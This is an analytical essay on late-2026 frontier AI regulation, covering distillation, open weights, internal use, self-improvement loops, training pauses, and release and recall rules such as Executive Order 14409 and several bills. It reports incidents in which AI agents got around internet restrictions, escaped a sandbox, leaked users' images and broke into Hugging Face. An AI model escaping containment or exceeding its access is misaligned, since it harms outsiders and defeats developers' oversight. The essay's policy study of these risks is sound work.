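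The sanctions bill apparently hadn't become law by mid-November, despite an unconfirmed report in July that the House had passed it. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage at that point in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, arguing that slower copying would give the United States more time to develop its own models safely. Supporters also argue that a student model may pick up a teacher's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and that copying lets rivals undercut companies that paid for the research.

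Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, rejects the word "theft" for distillation and regards it as a way of learning from published results, much as the American companies learned from other people's books and websites. Masnick also points out that Anthropic paid authors a large settlement over its pirated library. American developers also train on other companies' outputs. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines used several models, including China's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. China has promised countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to hold back Chinese firms.

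The safety argument for these measures is weaker than the commercial one. A law that singles out foreign copiers may protect American companies' investment, but a student model without safeguards is dangerous wherever its developer is based and whether or not the developer paid for the training data. A rule meant to make student models safer would have to apply to the models themselves.

### The dispute over open weights

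In July 2026, the argument about distillation merged with one about open weights after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model not far behind the best American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against overseas models that were "stealing from our great companies". Some people claimed that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5, but several people told Masnick they couldn't see how, since Fable 5 had been out only a short time and offline for part of it. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that K3 had brought a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

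Reports that the administration might ban or limit open-weight models led Nvidia to organise an open letter defending them. The signatories argued that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and let customers adapt a model and keep control of their data without depending on one supplier. OpenAI and Google signed some days later. Anthropic didn't sign but said it opposed a ban. Masnick contends that the restrictions Anthropic does favour would remove most of what makes open models useful. He worries more that limits would make the world's software depend on Chinese models, because developers elsewhere would keep building with them.

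The case for limiting open weights is that once they are released, anyone can retrain the model, and neither its developer nor a regulator can reverse the change or cut off the user. Ord points out that open weights matter somewhat less when inference is expensive. This reduces the risk a little, but not from someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

Both sides have a point, but about different rules. American law can stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but it can't withdraw K3. A ban on using Chinese weights would mainly deprive law-abiding businesses of a cheap model, while a hacker would keep running a downloaded copy. Limits on open weights therefore make the most sense before release, for the few models whose misuse would be catastrophic, and in a country that has some authority over the developer.

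### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

Williams and colleagues, of GovAI, recommend that governments act in stages, starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and the people who modify their models. Any later binding law on the original developers should require them to plan for modification. Direct duties on modifiers should come after that, if harm from modified models shows that the guidance and the developers' duties aren't enough.

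Their main reason is the number and variety of modifiers. Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023, and modifiers range from single students to multinationals. Rules for all of them would burden small firms most and strain a regulator's resources. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to judge what a change has done. Original developers are fewer and richer, and they know their models better. They can test how dangerous a model becomes after likely changes, leave a safety margin for those changes, vet customers and restrict heavy fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused harm, though they think this may be because the link is hard to prove.

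One objection to upstream duties is that they can't reach later changes, and Williams and colleagues concede much of this. No developer can foresee every modification, and many of the upstream measures are impractical for open models. A regulator with power only over the original developer can't act against a modifier who makes a model dangerous. A large company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. A victim could sue the modifier after an accident, but would have to prove carelessness with very little information about how the model works.

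They therefore sketch a direct rule for a small group of people who modify models that the law already covers. It would apply to modifiers who knowingly alter the safeguards significantly, or who have other reason to think that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in capability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. They suggest setting the compute threshold very high at first, for example at a tenth of the threshold for original developers. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the change hadn't raised the risk too far or that new precautions had dealt with it.

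In the EU, a tenth of the threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The company that used 5 × 10²³ FLOP to make its model better at finding software flaws would fall below that, but the rule would probably still cover it because it aimed for a large improvement in a skill that attackers could use. This is a clear improvement on the one-third test, although criminals won't register and the rule depends on modifiers judging their own work honestly.

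Waiting for harm before adopting a rule on people who modify models is reasonable for hosted models, because the developer can step in meanwhile. Waiting is riskier for open-weight models, because the original developer's duties end at release and the evidence that the rule was needed might be a serious attack. A duty limited to people who knowingly remove safeguards or develop dangerous capabilities would burden few others, so governments have little reason to delay it.

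## Rules on training runs and on a developer's own use of its models

In the second of Toby Ord's two scenarios, developers use extra inference compute to build better models instead of to serve customers. A model uses a lot of compute to produce unusually good answers, the developer trains a new model on those answers, and the new, more capable model repeats the process. All of this can happen inside the company before any outsider has used either model.

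### How a model can help train its successor

Ord calls the first step amplification and the second distillation. The clearest working example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned to predict the results of its own searches. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind trained a network on those games, and that network guided a stronger search in the next round. According to Ord, the program took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours could beat it 100 games to nil. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which works out at about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes.

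The final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

In a language-model version, the developer would take answers that a model reached through a long chain of reasoning and train a new model to give the same answers directly. If a 500-token answer can replace a 20,000-token one, each answer takes a fortieth of the compute. The developer can then have the new model reason at length and repeat the process. A less ambitious method uses the model only to produce training text. The model writes many proofs and programs, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the developer adds those to the pretraining data for the next model. Forethought adds that a model could also draft and edit essays, or filter out the worst human writing.

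Nobody knows how far this can go with language models. The rules of Go determine who won, so a model that trains on its own games soon stops making bad moves. Results in mathematics and programming can be checked almost as clearly, but in most other work a model could end up learning its own mistakes. Ord also warns that the gains may level off after a few rounds, or that each round may need a larger model. In October 2025 he wrote that no company had visibly made the method work for language models, though OpenAI had reportedly used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. He also noted that xAI had used about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, which didn't seem to have improved the model much.

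There is more evidence of a broader loop, in which models do part of the research and engineering behind their successors. According to Fudan University's summary of figures that Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code each quarter as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and a better measure is how fast the models improve. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. METR is a nonprofit that assesses AI models and has been examining Anthropic's since October. None of these figures shows whether Anthropic uses Ord's cycle of amplification and distillation.

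The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says today's models can't do this but may be able to "in the near future".

### Why a rule at release comes too late

A company running such a loop could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Politicians and the public can't react to a model they have never tried, so Ord expects less regulation before the company releases it and a greater shock when it does. He wants developers to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

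In 2026, models harmed outsiders while their developer was still training or testing them, which gave a more immediate reason to act before release. In one OpenAI training task, an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* also lists unauthorised access to government websites among the incidents. The people affected weren't OpenAI's customers, and no rule about releasing models or serving users would have protected them.

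### Duties that already apply before release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

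The developer doesn't need the state's approval before it starts using a model, and the state gains no power to stop that use. The duty covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less, the company could use most of them internally without reporting on them. The rules on incidents are narrow too. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If an agent gets around its internet restrictions and hurts nobody, the incident probably counts only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

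Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as evidence that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and another that they actually follow.

The EU's duties begin earlier for a model intended for the market. The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can fall before training ends. For a model above the threshold, the duty to assess serious risks applies from the large pretraining run onwards. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories run light tests at set points during development, such as after using a certain amount of training compute, and a full evaluation before release. Ord notes that the code also requires them to take inference compute into account.

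Ord describes the Act as requiring oversight only once a model is on the EU market. That oversimplifies the rules for a model the developer intends to sell, because some duties apply before the model reaches the market. It is more accurate for a model the developer keeps for itself, because the duties fall on a "provider", and a developer normally becomes one by placing the model on the market.

Matteo Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a developer uses only internally. On one side, the Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU "for own use", which plausibly include an in-house coding agent. Recital 97 then treats a developer's model as on the market once it is part of a system that the developer has put into service. On the other side, the Act exempts research, testing and development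 before a model reaches the market, and Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

A model that writes most of a company's code or the training data for its next product is hard to describe as not "essential" to that product. But this argument is strongest where the company uses the system in Europe, and most leading developers do their research elsewhere. A company that trains a model in California, uses it only there and never sells it has a good case that the Act doesn't apply.

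### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its federal proposal of June 2026, called transparency alone "no longer sufficient". In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and asked companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, he outlined a law to enforce this slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would cover companies with models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, describes the law's five principles in detail.

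Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it, before they start using it internally and before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Government bodies, or outside firms licensed by the government, would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release under procedures set out in law. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.

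The fourth principle would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve future ones, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The fifth would raise safety and security standards as a model's abilities grow. The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a set level of ability without meeting the standard for that level. OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss is one way to define such a level.

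In the risk assessment before internal use, evaluators can test the model itself, so a block at that stage can respond to how the model behaves. In the assessment before training, they can examine only the previous model and the developer's security and plans, and they may be badly wrong about what the new model will learn. A block on training therefore makes most sense when something is already visibly missing, such as adequate protection for the weights.

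### What a waiting period would slow

The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. The table shows how many generations a developer could complete in a year if each wait stopped all progress towards the next model.

| Time to build each generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
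| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

A 60-day wait would reduce a developer's speed by at most a quarter if each generation takes six months, and by at most two-thirds if each takes one month. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because the developer's staff would carry on with the help of older models. Slowing the faster loop more suits Amodei's aim, since that is the one people would struggle to follow, and the wait gives researchers time to study each model before it helps to build the next.

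The rule would need a careful definition of a new model. AlphaGo Zero went through more than a thousand rounds of improvement in what DeepMind could reasonably call one training run. If the wait begins only when training ends, a developer could run Ord's entire loop inside a single run and wait only once. If every checkpoint counts as a new model, ordinary RL would trigger the wait thousands of times, because it also repeatedly trains a model on its own attempts. It would be better to test the model's ability at regular points during the run, and start the wait whenever a checkpoint proved much more capable than the last model that had finished its wait.

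Anthropic has begun its own trial of a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei says that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that the company may lengthen the wait.

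Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 days to pressure from investors and competitors. Waiting 60 to 90 days would disrupt Anthropic much more. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and two more models on November 9, 48 days later. If it finished training these models at similar intervals and each was a large enough advance to require a wait, a 60-day wait would keep one model out of research until after the next was ready.

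The exemption is sensible, because a strong model may be the best tool for finding faults in itself, but it is hard to police. If engineers use the new model to find errors in the software that runs RL training, fixing those errors might close a route by which agents escape, and might also make the next model learn faster. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, objects that Anthropic decides for itself whether such work qualifies for the exemption. An evaluator who can read the instructions given to the model could check those decisions, but would need to understand the research well enough to disagree.

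### What it takes to stop a training run

Both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a two-week halt to RL on the latest models OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned RL run until August 28. Anthropic took a narrower step that summer, pausing its higher-risk RL environments (the sets of tasks and tools a model practises with) for several weeks.

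It makes sense that these pauses applied to RL. In pretraining a model only predicts text, but in RL it may run code, browse websites and try any route to a higher score. Pausing RL stops the activity in which agents can escape containment. The developer can also save a checkpoint and resume later without wasting the compute already used.

OpenAI's September pause was much wider. The company stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An agent with internet access can cause the same trouble during a test as during training, so stopping training alone would have left much of the danger. By the start of December, it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

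In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if safety and security aren't good enough by then. Amodei said the next generation needed a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than Anthropic then had, according to Sky TG24's *Anthropic, ecco le cinque regole per un'IA più sicura secondo Amodei* (2026). He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company has also put off full internal use of a frontier model, a rarer step than delaying a release.

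People do most of the work during the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It now requires its most sensitive models to run on clusters that few employees can access. Staff are also revising the RL environments and pretraining data, and small-scale research continues.

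Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. The bigger problem is losing time to competitors. Amodei calls six weeks extremely significant in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay applies to pretraining, so it still leaves Anthropic a good deal of room to make progress by using RL on models it has already pretrained. A law that could halt only pretraining would have the same weakness as OpenAI's proposed limit on loss, so the power to block training needs to cover RL too.

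### Safety cases for training

Companies have so far decided for themselves when it is safe to resume. A more demanding approach is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed something close to this on November 30. Each time a company's models were about to exceed an agreed limit on capability, the company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first limit, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

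The incidents of 2026 suggest that a safety case for a large RL run would have to show that the agents can't reach the open internet, that the developer's monitors detect attempts to do so, that thieves can't take the weights, and that someone has the authority to stop the run at once. Outsiders could test the first two claims by attacking the environment before the run begins.

A case made at the start can't account for everything the model will learn. R1-Zero's mathematics score more than quadrupled during a single stage of RL, and a model's skill at escaping could rise as quickly. The developer would therefore have to renew the case during the run. Amodei's September essay suggested a similar system of checkpoints. As NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes it, a model that reached a set level of ability could advance or go into use only with evidence of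 specific safety properties.

The two companies differ over who would judge the evidence. Amodei wants government agencies to have the power to stop a run. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce their limits and what role governments should play. Without an outside judge, a safety case only helps OpenAI organise a decision that it already makes alone.

### Enforcement, rivals and incumbents

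Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The blog concedes that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a law can't rely on every developer preparing to sell shares. Regulators would need their own evidence of when a run starts and what the chips are doing, which depends on auditing compute by purpose.

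Companies can also easily write bad risk assessments on purpose. thezvi supports requiring the assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game, and asks who would audit it. Embedding outside evaluators in the companies is the best available answer. Anthropic has agreed to host them and OpenAI has promised to do the same, but thezvi finds that the evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their technical secrets. Limited access matters more for rules on training and internal use than for rules on release, because evaluators who can't see the research can't tell whether a new model is being used in it.

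The American developers are so close together that a company that waits while its rivals don't could lose most of its lead. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with other companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. Competition law is another obstacle, and Amodei has suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He regards voluntary promises as a stopgap, because one company abandoning its commitments is enough to endanger the public. A legally required wait for every American developer would deal with this problem within the United States.

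Amodei's proposal wouldn't bind Chinese companies. President Trump has used the risk that China will catch up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's answer is to protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and doing more against the theft and distillation of models. Unless those measures work, American companies will lose some of their lead each time they wait two or three months.

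Other critics suspect that the rules would benefit the companies proposing them. Asianet Newsable reports concerns that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established developers more influence over industry standards. This objection is much stronger against some of the five principles than others. A waiting period burdens whoever has just built a much more capable model, usually a leading company, and a small developer far behind the frontier would never have to wait. Audits, resident evaluators and highly secure clusters cost about the same whatever a company's size, and a young company approaching the frontier would have to pay for all of them at once.

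Some politicians think the plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi replies that Amodei hasn't explained this last belief, and asks whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Such a pause would largely remove his first reason, so his position would depend on the other two.

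No American law yet lets an agency block or delay a training run. Such a law becomes more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill but that the White House may resist. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

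## Rules on releasing a model and on withdrawing it

Most of the American government's interventions so far have come around a model's release. No American agency can block a training run, but on June 12, 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two finished models the same day.

A release rule applies either when a developer intends to release a model or when a test has shown that the model can do something dangerous. It may require the developer to publish information, give the government early access, wait, or obtain the government's consent. Publication and early access both leave the decision with the developer, but early access lets the government use the time before release to prepare, for instance by getting software companies to repair flaws that the model can find. A compulsory wait guarantees that time, and a consent requirement lets the government block the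 release.

California's SB 53 relies on developers publishing transparency reports. The state doesn't review the model first, and a worrying test result doesn't prevent release. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it became law and wrote that the requirements would formalise what many leading companies already did.

A test result is a more precise trigger than an intended release because it shows what the model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such a trigger discourages developers from testing. This matters less if the government runs the test, although the government first has to get access to the model.

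### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had called off a signing in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the final order was narrower than the May draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which benchmark results make a model a "covered frontier model".

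Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

News reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, say the 30 days come before public release. In the order itself, they come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners in April, well ahead of any wider release. Under the order's wording, the government would see such a model before those partners did.

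The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify as covered.

The administration finished the framework by August 3 but didn't publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

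### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and suspended them three days later, according to Asia Times. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of requests.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied.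 A citizenship rule can be hard to apply quickly because an online service may have no record of its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), told other developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to check nationality.

The government didn't explain the security concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that it involved a narrow jailbreak, in which someone asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that recalling models for such findings would halt nearly all new releases. This is the company's account, based partly on what officials had told it verbally. In *House lawmakers introduce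 bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, published by his office, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, took the restriction as a sign of how advanced the models' hacking abilities were.

The government lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Customers had been without both models for 19 days.

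Extensive testing before release, some of it by the government, did not prevent a recall three days later. Under any release rule, new evidence will sometimes emerge after launch, so the law needs a standard for reopening the decision. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. It thought the June directive lacked such a process.

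### The case for the order and the objections

Even some critics of the order accept its central idea. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls security review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. Giving defenders a few weeks' start with a model that finds software flaws has obvious value. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can check the flaws that models find and divide up the work of repairing them. Keeping the benchmarks classified also helps, because developers can't tune a model to tests they haven't seen.

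Most of the objections concern secrecy. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but criticised its unclear criteria for covered models, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. The Register also raised the concern that the government would help decide which companies get the best models early. Senators wrote to the administration on August 4 asking for a clear public framework, which they said would reassure industry and allies (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

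There is also doubt about how voluntary the system is. Conner calls it "de facto" licensing. De Mooy thinks companies probably believe resisting would be worse for them than complying, and mentions the two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same period. After June 12, any developer thinking of refusing had to consider that the Commerce Department could stop its model by other means. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google did.

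De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the tests secret. American export rules for encryption worked this way. The government published the key length that brought a product under control but not how it assessed the product. The equivalent for AI would be a public list of hacking abilities that lead to a review. This seems right, because a developer needs to know that a model able to break into a network unaided will face a review, and learning this doesn't help the developer pass or fail the test.

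### Bills that would go further

Senator Mark Warner introduced S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on July 21. The bill covers any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so. A new board would develop the tests for this. Developers would have to register a covered model and give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. This would include handing over the weights and the software needed to run the model, so the NSA could test it without relying on the developer's service.

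The government still couldn't refuse a release. The NSA would only share guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the bill doesn't cover unfinished tests or disputed results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another proposal with the same weakness. If the tester has a deadline and no veto, the rule works only to the extent that the tester has the staff and tools to keep up with releases.

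A developer that failed to give access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, and a court could impose more. The Tribune reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, so the minimum fine would be about 0.05% of its daily revenue. The developer would have seven days to avoid the penalty by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. It turns part of their Great American AI Act draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time they release it, much as in California. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside evaluators.

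The bill's emergency power is much stronger than anything in Warner's. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines much as SB 53 does. A provisional order could last 45 days. After a hearing, or if the developer didn't ask for one, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it on fresh findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. But the power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If McCandlish is right about the Claude models of 2026, the secretary couldn't use this power against most of them.

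Anthropic's own draft, the AEGIS Act, became public in October through a Politico report. It would require the company to test its models and publish the results. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other agency could act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The harm would have to be imminent, be large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Anthropic's June framework, which also called for a power to block or delay releases, listed AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth danger (Quartz, 2026), but the draft gives no power to block a model on that ground.

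Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later call for a federal minimum that states can exceed.

| | What starts the duty | Duty at or before release | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
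|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified large model | Publish a report | Nobody | In force in California |
| Order 14409 | Result on classified cyber benchmarks | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Nobody | In force |
| S.5061 | Ability to perform seriously dangerous tasks | Register the model and give the NSA 21 days' access | Nobody | Introduced, unlikely to pass this session |
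| FRONTIER Act | Release of a new or substantially modified large model | Publish a report | Commerce Secretary | Introduced, revision planned |
| AEGIS Act | Release of a new model by a large developer | Test the model and publish a report | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |

The Fable case would have gone differently under the two proposals that would let the government stop a model. Under AEGIS, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, the department would almost certainly have failed. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could have suspended Fable for the same 19 days on a preliminary judgment, and courts could have reviewed the order during that time only on constitutional grounds. But the secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and what would end it.

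The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only way for the government to stop a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping valuable technology from foreign rivals. Courts would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems slowed or shut down. Rep. Ted Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach that prompted the bill began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

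None of these bills had become law by early December. Bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Anthropic's text was still an early private draft in November (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would let states keep laws stricter than the FRONTIER Act, but the new bill text hadn't appeared a week later. The new Democratic majorities will probably press for rules on frontier models, though Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the rules' scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

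### Why downloaded weights can't be withdrawn

Anthropic could obey the June directive within hours because its customers used a hosted service and never held the weights.

If Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on June 9, people around the world would have had three days to download them. The government could have stopped further distribution from American sites and told American companies to delete their copies, but a user in another country could have kept running the model and copying it.

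The bills don't solve this. The FRONTIER Act would extend a suspension to fine-tuned versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, which would help against an American company that renamed a suspended model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't obviously cover an unconnected person with a downloaded copy. Under S.5061, part of what a developer must do to avoid a fine is withdraw its model from commerce, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't fully do.

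One sensible precaution is to release a model in stages, first as a hosted service and then, some months later, as weights if nothing alarming has happened. The FRONTIER Act partly supports this approach, because it treats releasing an existing model's weights as a possible substantial modification that needs its own risk assessment and report, but it doesn't require a wait between the two steps.

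### A test result depends on the inference budget

A capability test measures what a model does with a given number of tokens. AISI's simulated 32-step attack takes 30 million tokens or more, so a regulator that ran it with 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including any that could finish with enough tokens.

*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, identifies three problems that this creates for regulation. The first, "threshold decoupling", is the problem Ord raised for compute thresholds. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, but matched the reported performance of o1. The example is imperfect because R1 also gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, which is part of training.

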